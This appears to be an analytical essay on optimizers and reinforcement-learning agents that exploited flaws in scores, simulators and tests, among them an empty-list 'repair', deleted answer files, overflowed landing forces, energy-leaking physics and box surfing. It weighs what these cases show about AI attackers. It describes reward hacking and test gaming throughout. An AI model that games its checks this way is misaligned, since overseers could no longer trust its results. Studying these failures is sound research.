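# Optimizers that found unanticipated exploits, and what they show about non-human attackers

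## Optimizers, exploits and the argument built on them

An optimizer is a procedure that generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and keeps or builds on the best. Researchers have used optimizers to shape lenses, steer robots, play video games and repair software. Since the 1990s they have also repeatedly reported optimizers returning candidates whose excellent scores depended on a flaw in the simulator, the hardware or the scoring rule that nobody on the team had noticed. For years these stories circulated mostly by word of mouth, often as jokes. Some writers on AI safety now cite them as evidence that a non-human attacker would find kinds of failure that no human defender has imagined.

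MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg returned a version that always outputs an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories from the people who ran the experiments, describes the case. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk by one of GenProg's makers, also reports it and adds that more tests produced a better repair.

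Another experiment was part of a project that used evolution to repair assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor runs). Schulte, Forrest and Weimer describe the project in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). The tests compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, though all of them were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. The comparison routine gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so the other candidates scored perfectly too.

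The team had half expected something like this. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, the 2009 paper that introduced the method, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues warned that a program that removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the system, and they advised running candidates in a sealed-off environment. They were warning about damage to the machine and did not mention that a deletion might earn a perfect score.

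### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. It copies a data structure, changes the copy at random, and uses a score, which researchers in this field call "fitness", to select which copies reproduce. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the score for a legged robot might be the distance it walks before it falls, and the algorithm breeds the controllers that made it walk farthest.

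GenProg's 2009 version is small enough to follow in full. One of its test programs computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but if the first number is zero, it prints the right answer and then loops forever. The engineer supplies a test that exposes the bug (0 and 55 should give 55, and the program should stop) and tests of behaviour the repair must preserve (1071 and 1029 should give 21). The search then runs as follows.

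1. Make a population of 40 variants of the faulty program.
2. Compile each variant and run it on all the tests. Its score is 1 × (tests of required behaviour passed) + 10 × (tests of the bug passed). A variant that does not compile scores zero, as about a third of them did.
3. Discard the zeros and draw parents at random from the rest, with a chance proportional to score.
4. Cross each parent with the original program, exchanging some of the statements after a randomly chosen point.
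5. Mutate the results. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps it for another, or inserts another after it, with equal odds.
6. Repeat until some variant passes every test, or until ten generations have gone by.

For the divisor program, the search found the repair a person would have made, an instruction to exit immediately after printing the answer. A little over half of the runs succeeded, and successful runs averaged about 41 evaluations.

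The weights in step 2 can favour a useless program during the search. Weimer and colleagues discuss a variant that discards the whole algorithm, prints the second number and stops. It passes the bug test, where 55 is the right answer, but gives 1029 where it should give 21. With five tests of required behaviour and one of the bug, the original program scores 5, a correct repair scores 15 and this variant scores at least 10. The variant is therefore more likely to become a parent than the original, which nearly works. Weimer and colleagues report that their settings seemed to work well on most of the programs they studied, and they rely on the tests of required behaviour to keep such a variant from being accepted as a finished repair.

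None of the six steps refers to what a common divisor is. This is blind search, which varies candidates using only the score, without any understanding of the system it is working on. Returning nothing takes less code than sorting, for example, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole in the score is often simpler to reach than the result the experimenter had in mind.

More tests help, but each one closes only the gap it covers. GenProg's first task was to repair a small web server with a security hole in the code that receives data from visitors. The five tests only fetched pages, and GenProg removed the server's ability to receive data. With a sixth test that sent data, GenProg produced a proper repair. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's makers, explains that tests specify only part of what a program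 should do, so it is always possible to construct a wrong program that passes them.

*Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of the field, reports that GenProg's largest evaluation counted 55 of 105 bugs as repaired. A re-analysis cited in *Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring* (2015) found only 2 of the 55 patches correct and attributed the rest to mistakes in the experimental set-up and weak tests. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with the exit code for success. Most of the 53 wrong patches are unremarkable results of a search whose score was easy to satisfy.

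### How reinforcement learning compares

Reinforcement learning is the other main way of producing these exploits. An agent acts step by step in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation, to collect more total reward. Because nobody tells it which actions are right, it has to try them, including some that look unpromising.

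One common method keeps an estimate of how good each situation is. Take noughts and crosses, with a table that lists the estimated chance of winning from every position. Each undecided position starts at 0.5. After a move the agent nudges the value of the earlier position S towards the value of the later position S′:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

The constant α sets how far V(S) moves toward V(S′). If α is 0.1 and the move wins the game, so that V(S′) is 1, then V(S) rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games, high values spread back from winning positions to the positions that lead to them.

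Evolutionary methods judge a candidate by its results over whole games. They count its wins and give credit to everything it did, including moves that made no difference. A reinforcement learner can assign credit to single steps. If a stray action sets off a bug that awards points, the learner raises its estimates for the situations just before the bug and starts to steer back towards them. An evolutionary run favours the exploit only if it raises the candidate's total score enough for the candidate to leave more descendants than its rivals. The two methods differ in speed and in what they can build on, but in both the designer's intention guides the search only through a score, and points gained from a bug count as much as any others.

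### Exploits, classes and checks

An exploit is a way of getting a high score or breaking a system by using a flaw its designers did not intend to leave. This definition covers both the empty list and a break-in through a web server. Its breadth is convenient but a little risky, because the argument about attackers moves from the first kind of case to the second.

A failure class is a kind of flaw with a single mechanism, and an instance is one occurrence of it in one system. For example, seven of the ten programs that GenProg repaired in 2009 had a buffer overflow, meaning that they copied data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. These are seven instances of one class, and a defender who knows the class can search for more.

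An abstraction is a simplified description that designers use to reason about a system, as when an engineer treats transistors as logic gates. Whoever wrote the comparison test for GenProg pictured a program as something that reads input and writes output, but real programs can also delete files. Weimer reports a similar slip with a limit on processor time meant to catch programs stuck in a loop. GenProg produced programs that sleep forever, which use no processor time while sleeping.

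A success check is the automatic test, such as a score or a crash detector, that determines whether a search has found something. Security researchers call it an oracle. In program repair, the failing test is called the "bug oracle" and the tests that must keep passing are called the "regression oracle". A search can pick out only what its success check registers, and the check is itself software, with its own bugs. When Weimer's group worked on the programming language PHP, their code and PHP's test system interpreted the number that reports how a process ended in different ways, so a patch that made the program crash every time counted as a pass.

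A search prior is a searcher's tendency to try some candidates before others. It can come from training, experience or the way the candidates are encoded. GenProg inserts only statements that already occur somewhere in the program, and it concentrates its changes on the lines that the failing test runs through. But a third of its mutations are deletions, so it can easily produce programs that do less than the original. Human programmers have search priors too, and hardly any of them would try to fix a broken sorting routine by making it return nothing.

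### The argument from optimizers to attackers

The case for worrying about non-human attackers has five premises.

1. Optimizers have used flaws that their experimenters did not foresee.
2. Some of these flaws were new in kind.
3. Broad search finds such flaws as a matter of course.
4. Human attackers seldom do.
5. A capable AI attacker would resemble these optimizers in the respects that matter.

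Therefore, if a system has withstood human attackers and its defenders have checked it for every known failure class, that is weak evidence that it is safe against a capable AI attacker.

Premise 1 is easy to grant. The people who ran the experiments report being surprised themselves. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They concede that this is a fact about the experimenter's state of mind, and they warn that other people's surprises look foolish in hindsight. Those cautions are fair, but the premise is true if some experimenters overlooked some flaws.

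Premise 2 requires much more, because an experimenter can overlook a flaw of a familiar kind, as programmers do every day with buffer overflows. A flaw is new in kind only if no relevant expert has described its class before, and that depends largely on how finely one sorts flaws into classes. After the GenProg episodes, Weimer drew up questions to ask about any test: could an empty program pass it, or an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes? A reader who thinks testers should have been asking these questions all along will class the empty list as a familiar kind of flaw. Another may count it as new, because a search that rewrites the program raises problems that tests written for human programmers never had to handle.

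The words "as a matter of course" make premise 3 a claim about frequency, and that claim is also disputed. Lehman and colleagues believe that such surprises are common, but they collected good stories, and a rate can't be calculated from that selection. Calculating one would require knowing how many searches found nothing or only flaws of a known kind.

The optimizer cases provide no evidence about premise 4, which is a claim about people. Evidence for or against it has to come from the history of computer security and from human players of the same games. The premise is easy to overlook because the stories lead readers to compare the optimizer with the experimenter, who was trying to get some work done, when the argument needs a comparison with a person who was trying to break the system.

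Premise 5 extends the argument from laboratory searches to AI systems that might attack something, and it is the most disputed premise. GenProg made random edits and kept what scored well, whereas a language model trained on human writing starts with a search prior drawn largely from ideas people have already written down. Le Goues and colleagues mention a related suspicion that repair tools built on such models may do worse on newly discovered vulnerabilities, for which the training data contain few precedents. This concerns fixing flaws, and it may or may not hold for finding them. However, an AI system can make a very large number of attempts against an automatic success check, as GenProg did, and even a model that has read about every known class of failure could stumble on a new one.

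The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. A defender's checklist of known classes is weak evidence if attackers of any kind often find flaws outside it, so this half doesn't need premise 4. If premise 4 is false, and people regularly find new kinds of flaw, the checklist was never much protection against people either. A record of having withstood human attack loses its value only if the AI attacker can find flaws that the human attackers would have missed. Without premise 4, there is little reason to think it can, beyond its greater speed and number of attempts.

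## What counts as an unimagined failure class

Premise 2, that some of these flaws were new in kind, is hard to test because "unanticipated" can mean anything from "the programmer forgot to check" to "nobody had ever described such a thing". We can separate these meanings by asking who failed to foresee the flaw (the experimenter, the specialists or everyone), what failed (the score, the implementation or the abstraction), and whether the flaw was a new instance of a known class or a new class.

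A failure class is unimagined if no relevant expert had described it when the search found the exploit. The experimenter is often not the relevant expert, since someone who breeds robots for a video game is rarely an expert on all the ways the game's software can fail.

### Who failed to foresee it

NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) is a 2005 video game in which the player trains robots that evolve while the game runs. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb up and over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a "little-known bug" in Torque, the game engine (ready-made software for graphics and movement) that NERO's team used.

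If the bug was little known, somebody knew about it, so the wiggle that surprised the NERO team might not have surprised an experienced Torque developer. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how the wiggle defeated the engine, so we can't classify the flaw exactly from their account. But their account gives no reason to think it was a new kind of flaw.

Specialists can also know something so well that they never write it down. Marc Schoenauer's team used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The algorithm found layouts that did very well on a standard geological score based on how the waves line up. But the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert remarked that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them. Geologists had always known that the ground doesn't look like that,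 but they had never needed to specify it for a computer.

### What gave way

The score fails when everything works as designed but the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, as with GenProg's empty list. The implementation fails when code or hardware doesn't do what its designers intended. The abstraction fails when the parts work as intended but the real system does something the designers' description left out, as when an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Asking whether a repair would change the scoring rule, the code, or the description often helps to tell these cases apart.

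Lehman and colleagues sort their cases differently, into four categories. Two of these, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", roughly match failures of the score and of the implementation. The other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond the experimenter's expectations and results that resemble biology. They have no separate category for failures of abstraction. For example, they list an evolved chip that relied on stray electrical effects among the legitimate solutions, and the following case among the misspecified fitness functions.

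William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Punch's evolutionary algorithm scored each arrangement using a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. It found one with very low energy, in which all the atoms sat on the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model to keep the atoms apart, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

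Lehman and colleagues don't give the model's formula, but a well-known one shows how this can happen. In 1938 the physicist Richard Buckingham proposed that the energy of two atoms at a distance r is

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term makes the atoms repel each other and the second makes them attract. At ordinary distances the balance between them is about right. But as r shrinks towards zero, the first term levels off at A while the second falls without limit, so the formula assigns the lowest energy to two atoms in the same place. In most simulations this does no harm, because the atoms start at sensible distances and the repulsion keeps them there. A search that can place atoms anywhere may start with two atoms so close that the formula pulls them together.

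If something like this happened to Punch, the code was correct and low energy was what the physicists wanted, but the formula didn't describe carbon accurately at distances it wasn't built for. One could also say that the score failed, since the formula was the score, and the two explanations overlap whenever a model supplies the score. Either way, the physicists all knew that atoms can't share a point, and using a model outside its valid range is a well-known mistake among people who build models.

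Some exploits of a gap between model and reality work only in the model, while others work in reality, and the difference matters a lot for the argument about attackers. The carbon model left out something that real carbon does, so the exploit worked only in the model and nobody could have built the result. The evolved radio worked on the actual device because it relied on something that real circuits do but the designers' description left out. An attacker needs an exploit that works in reality, as the radio's did, unless the target is the simulator itself or someone who trusts its results.

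### Two flaws that already had names

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving programs to stop aircraft on a runway (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). The incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. Each program chose a new pressure for every 10 metres of cable, and a simulator scored the landing, with penalties for running past 335 metres, putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable, slowing the pilot by more than 2.8 g or exceeding the aircraft's structural limit. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

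Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. They seemed to stop even heavy bombers without strain.

Published accounts of the flaw differ. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created a force so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed, meaning the number was too large to store and rolled over to zero. A force of zero can't hurt the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so the landing got a perfect score. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, reports instead that the programs returned "not-a-number", a value that computers use for results with no meaning, such as zero divided by zero, and that the simulator didn't handle it properly. He adds that the fault was easy to spot once someone traced a single simulated landing.

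Both accounts could describe the same event. The simulator ran in Java, where a decimal number that grows too large becomes "infinity", and infinity minus infinity gives not-a-number. Java treats not-a-number as never greater than any other value, so a rule that adds a penalty when the force exceeds 360 kilonewtons would add nothing if the force were not-a-number. This is only a reconstruction, but it shows how an overflow could produce the value Feldt describes.

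On either account, a security engineer in 1997 could have named this class of failure. The 1985 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines infinity and not-a-number because calculations sometimes go wrong in these ways. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket failed less than a minute after launch because its guidance software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. That failure made overflow a widely known software error.

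Feldt fixed the fault, checked the simulator for others and restarted the experiment. The problem then proved roughly as hard as he had thought. In the results he published in 1998, the best of 80 programs still failed on 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, and the worst failed on 3,609.

The other case comes from a graduate class in AI that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997. The final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that search through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network. It learned to open with a move extremely far away, which won many matches. The rival programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited.

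The way the network encoded its moves biased the search towards this exploit. Its output units used an exponential function so that it could choose from a wide range of squares, which meant that a modest change inside the network could produce a very large change in the coordinates. A player that could only pick squares near the existing pieces would never have found the exploit.

Security engineers call this kind of failure resource exhaustion. *CWE-400* (2006), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers programs that don't control how much memory an attacker can make them allocate, which closely matches the winning move. Attackers were already using the idea in real attacks. In September 1996, someone disrupted Panix, an internet provider in New York, by sending so many half-finished connection requests that its computers had no room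 for real ones.

Both exploits surprised the people involved, but overflow and exhaustion were already known failure classes. The argument about attackers concerns systems that defenders have already checked for every known class, and nobody seems to have checked these programs for either one. A reviewer with a list of known classes would probably have caught both flaws, so the cases are weak evidence against defenders' checklists. They do show that competent people leave familiar kinds of flaw in place, and that blind search can find them.

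### How a catalogue records classes

MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each kind of flaw a number, a definition, examples, and advice on finding and preventing it. It sorts entries into four levels, from most to least abstract, called "pillar", "class", "base" and "variant". A failure class in the sense used here could sit at any of these levels, not only at MITRE's "class". *CWE-190*, the entry on integer overflow, is a base entry under the pillar "Incorrect Calculation". It covers calculations written on the assumption that a result will be larger than the original value, when the result may be too big to store and may come out as a tiny or negative number.

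A single class can have thousands of instances. GCVE's public database lists 4,677 reported vulnerabilities under *Integer Overflow or Wraparound* and 5,973 under *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption*, the kind of flaw found in the noughts-and-crosses programs. The next overflow that somebody reports will be a new instance of a known class.

One of MITRE's examples resembles both of the 1997 cases. An image-processing library didn't limit the resources it would use for an image with a very large number of bands (layers of data, such as colours). Such an image could cause excessive memory use or an overflow. Feldt's programs and the evolved player also won by supplying a value that the receiving software wasn't built to handle.

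MITRE's entries on overflow and resource consumption both date from July 2006, nine years after the 1997 exploits. An entry can show that people knew about a class by a certain date, but the lack of an earlier entry doesn't show that they were unaware of it before then. The 1997 cases therefore need older evidence, such as the Ariane and Panix incidents.

### Broad classes and narrow ones

Whether a failure is new also depends on how broadly the classes are drawn. If "Incorrect Calculation" counts as a class, hardly any software flaw is new, because that class includes the flaw in Feldt's simulator, arguably the one in the carbon model, and many that nobody has made yet. If the classes are as narrow as "overflow in the hook force of an aircraft-braking simulator", every exploit is new. Anyone can therefore make premise 2 true or false by choosing how narrowly to describe the failure.

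Even a single catalogue doesn't settle how to classify failures. MITRE places integer overflow under "Incorrect Calculation" in its main hierarchy and under "Improper Input Validation" in another view of the same entries. It also warns that people use the term "integer overflow" for several different errors. It concedes that some people might not count certain clock and date overflows as weaknesses at all. One example is the overflow due in 2038, when many older systems will run out of room to count the seconds since 1970.

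MITRE requires a base entry to contain "sufficient details to provide specific methods for detection and prevention". By a similar standard, one can reasonably treat a class as known if somebody had described it, before the exploit, in enough detail to tell a defender what to look for. "Incorrect Calculation" fails this test because nobody can do much with the advice to avoid mistakes. Integer overflow passes, since MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective at detecting it, and rates fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs, as moderately effective. To prevent overflow, MITRE also advises programmers to pay attention to not-a-number calculations, so a careful reader would be on guard against either version of Feldt's bug.

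Resource exhaustion is less clear-cut. MITRE now lists *CWE-400* at the more abstract "class" level and discourages people from assigning real vulnerabilities to it. But the catalogue's narrower entry for excessive memory consumption gives a reviewer the specific task of finding each place where a number from outside the program determines how much memory it takes.

Whether the flaw in the carbon model was unimagined depends on who counts as a relevant expert. Feldt describes a standard technique called boundary-value testing, which tries the extremes of the permitted inputs and the points where behaviour changes abruptly. Setting the distance between two atoms to zero would be a natural test of this kind. The physicists who vetted the model may not have thought to try it, but a software tester could have suggested it. Counting only carbon physicists as experts makes the flaw look newer than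 it was, while counting everyone who ever published anything credits defenders with knowledge they had no practical way of finding. A reasonable compromise is to count the experts a careful defender would have had reason to consult, which for a computer model includes software testers.

None of the four main cases here is a good candidate for a new class. Gaps in an abstraction are a more promising place to look, because a defender who checks a system against its description won't find what the description leaves out. The usual examples from computer security are Rowhammer, which exploited physical effects in memory chips, and Spectre, which exploited timing effects in processors.

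### The problem of hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, and it affects the verdicts on the 1997 cases too. Someone who has read about a search that tried an absurdly distant move can easily say that a tester should have tried one. Similarly, anyone who judges that "a security engineer could have named the class" already knows the answer.

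The best protection against hindsight is to look for what people wrote before the exploit. The GenProg team's 2009 warning about deleted files at least partly passes this test. Feldt's 1998 paper stresses that the software used to evaluate evolved programs must be free from errors, because it is a single point of failure for the whole process. But Feldt had already caught his own programs exploiting such an error, so the remark probably reflects what that episode taught him rather than foresight.

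Written evidence from the time is often missing. Feldt quotes Peter Bentley, another researcher in evolutionary computation, who complained that such bugs "are never reported in any publication". Lehman and colleagues published the 1997 cases two decades after the events, and the two versions of Feldt's exploit show how much the details can change. Retelling can also make a flaw seem more novel than it was, because mentioning that someone already knew about it would weaken a story of astonishing discovery.

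Foresight can also be partial. MITRE's examples of integer overflow include a flaw in a mail program whose developers had taken particular care over security. In 2005 people knew about the flaw but thought it was unrealistic to exploit. By 2020 the technology had changed, and researchers found that exploiting it was easier than people had thought. People had already thought of the exploit but were wrong about whether it would work, so a longer list of failure classes would not have corrected them.

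For the cases still to come, the three questions call for the following evidence.

| Question | What to look for | What would support a claim of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Who failed to foresee the flaw? | Earlier writing by the experimenter and by specialists in the simulator, chip or game | No expert whom a careful defender would have consulted had described it |
| What gave way: the score, the implementation or the abstraction? | What the experimenters had to change to stop the exploit | A gap in the abstraction is the most promising sign, but not proof |
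| Was it a new instance or a new class? | An earlier description that would have told a defender what to check | No such description existed, even under another name |

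## Creatures and agents that exploited simulated physics

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them. People who evolve or train robots rely on simulators because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage. The program calculates the objects' positions at short intervals, called time steps, rather than continuously. It also tends to detect a collision only once two objects overlap, and then pushes them apart. Either shortcut can add energy that no muscle or motor supplied, and a search that scores creatures on speed or height will favour any creature that gains some of it.

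### Where the extra energy comes from

Picture a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Its frequency, in radians per second, is ω = √(k/m). The simplest way to simulate it is the explicit Euler method, which treats the velocity and the force as constant throughout each time step h:

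x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. When we put the new values into that formula, the terms containing xv cancel and leave

E_new = E × (1 + (ωh)²)

Roussel (2019) derives the same factor in *Symplectic integration methods*. On a suitably scaled graph of position against velocity, the true motion is a circle. The factor arises because Euler's method moves along a tangent to the circle, so each step ends slightly outside it.

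With ωh = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. With ωh = 0.3, it grows by 9% per step, or more than 5,000-fold in 100 steps. An object that vibrates three times as fast therefore gains energy far more than three times as quickly. Shorter steps help, but according to IPPP Durham's *Harmonic motion*, a page of university course notes, the energy still rises at every step, however short the step. Roussel describes a better remedy that needs no extra computation, a variant that updates the position first and then uses the new position to work out the new velocity. On the same graph, the simulated spring then follows a closed curve instead of spiralling outwards.

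Collisions can add energy in a similar way. Suppose a ball falls at 5 metres per second and the time step is 4 milliseconds. The ball moves 2 centimetres per step, so it can be just above the floor at one step and almost 2 centimetres inside it at the next. Pushing a real ball that far into a stiff floor would take work, and the floor could return no more energy than the work put in. The simulated ball reaches the same depth without doing that work, so the simulator adds energy when it pushes the ball out.

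If the simulator treats the floor as a spring of stiffness k, a ball at depth d can gain ½kd² of energy without having done the work of compressing the spring. The depth can be as large as vh, so the gain can reach ½k(vh)². Dividing by the ball's original energy, ½mv², gives kh²/m, which is (ωh)² again, except that ω now depends on the stiffness of the floor. Doubling the time step therefore quadruples the possible gain.

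### Bodies that gained energy for nothing

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published a system that evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's body evolved together with a small neural network that controlled the forces at its joints. A typical run had a population of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations.

Lehman, Sims and colleagues report that Sims's first simulator used the explicit Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion. But when he scored creatures on swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated numerical errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

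Lehman and colleagues don't say why small parts worked best, but the spring example suggests a reason. The joints in Sims's published design had springs that pushed a limb back when it bent too far. If the earlier version had them too, a small block rattling against the limit of its joint was nearly a weight on a spring. Its low mass would make ω large, and the energy gained per step grows with the square of ω.

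Sims's jumping creatures used a bug in the collision code. When two of a creature's body parts touched at the corners in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the bug in more detail.

Sims patched both. His published simulator used the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly. The simulator also shortened the step whenever objects overlapped by more than a set tolerance. He warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one due to rounding. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily a practical one. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still offers a video of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

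The problem persisted with a commercial physics engine. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with MathEngine in 1999 and early 2000. They limited the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved to move too violently for the time step of 0.05 seconds. Errors built up until the engine could no longer find a solution and the body parts flew off in random directions. To catch such creatures, Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings, checked for very high speeds and stopped simulating any creature that exceeded the limits.

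They had similar trouble with other engines, and concluded that an evolutionary search will "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses. Their conclusion agrees with Sims's warning, even though the two projects used different methods for joints and contacts. It somewhat supports premise 3, that broad search routinely finds flaws, but it is the judgement of experienced people, not a count of runs.

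Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the time step each robot needed, using shorter steps for robots with more cells on the assumption that they would be less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, they sank in again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

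Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Sims's creatures had exploited an error of fixed precision, but in Cheney's simulator the shape of the robot also determined how precisely the program simulated it. This is similar to a downgrade attack, in which an attacker gets a system to fall back on a weaker form of protection.

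### When the physics was right

A more accurate simulator would not have prevented some of the best-known exploits. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tall, rigid body would also fall over in reality, so a perfect simulator would have given it the same score. Sims changed the test by letting each creature settle to a stable height before he measured its speed.

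Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, but they exploited both of the measures he used to score them. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were static towers that got a high score without moving. He then scored them on the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new creatures had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

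Sims had suggested a different measure for jumping, the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, toppling raises the score very little, because the head becomes the lowest part as the foot rises. The loophole depended on a small detail of wording, and Krcah found it only by watching the creatures, because the scores looked like a great success.

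Taylor and Massey found more exploits when they scored simulated swimmers on distance. Some creatures gave one hard push and then drifted to a halt. Others began folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Such tricks could also keep a run from producing real swimmers, because a creature that pushed once did better than nearly everything else in the first generations, and its descendants often had no easy way to evolve proper swimming. Taylor and Massey thought that a careful enough score could exclude all the unwanted behaviour, but they had hoped a simple one would be enough.

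### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented later case, in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team couldn't move it.

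Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40%. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The reward didn't refer to boxes or ramps.

The agents first learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the shelter walls. 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

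But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers called this "box surfing". The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not the surfing.

Box surfing resulted from the way the team had programmed movement, not from an error in MuJoCo. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the force worked whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. In reality, a person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push the crate backward as hard as their hands pull it forward.

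Other tricks did rely on the physics engine. Baker and colleagues mention agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations to their advantage", but don't describe the exploits. OpenAI also said in its announcement that agents often use the environment or the engine in unintended ways, and Packt Hub relays examples. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

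Hiders also occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it forever. The fault was in the score, which didn't penalise leaving. The published version gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The publicity blurred these differences. OpenAI announced on Twitter, as quoted in The Sociable, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Only two of the six stages in the paper, box surfing and the defence against it, depended on something the designers had overlooked, and the physics engine was working properly in both.

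The surfing also didn't appear every time. Baker and colleagues got all six stages when they varied the layout of walls and rooms from game to game. Without the walls, they got four stages at most, and in most versions only two. When training processed too little experience in each update, the agents never reached the stage of locking away the ramps. A search can run for a very long time without finding an available exploit.

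### Known errors and unplanned routes

The three questions from the previous section give these answers.

| Case | Who failed to foresee it | What gave way | New instance or new class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Sims, at first; specialists in numerical methods knew about the error | The abstraction: the program moved objects in jumps, not continuously | New instance |
| Sims's corner-striking jumpers | Sims | The implementation of collisions | Probably a new instance, though the exact bug is unpublished |
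| Cheney's vibrating robots | Cheney's team | The abstraction, and a rule for choosing the time step | New instance, reached by an unusual route |
| Falling towers and pole-vaulters | Sims and Krcah | The score | New instances |
| Box surfing | OpenAI's team | The implementation of movement | New instance |
| Removing ramps and launching from them | OpenAI's team | The implementation of contact physics | Probably new instances |

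The first row is open to dispute. Sims got rid of the fast swimmers by changing code, which suggests a failure of the implementation. But Euler's method worked exactly as its formula specifies. The problem was that anyone watching the creatures would treat them as bodies obeying Newton's laws, which leaves out the energy that each time step adds.

This gap had been in textbooks for decades, although gaps of its kind seemed the most promising place to look for classes of exploit that no one had imagined. In the late 1960s, Erwin Fehlberg published the method that Sims switched to, which was designed to keep track of errors that build up from step to step. Box surfing wasn't entirely new either, since players of the 2004 game *Half-Life 2* had long been flying on objects they held beneath their feet.

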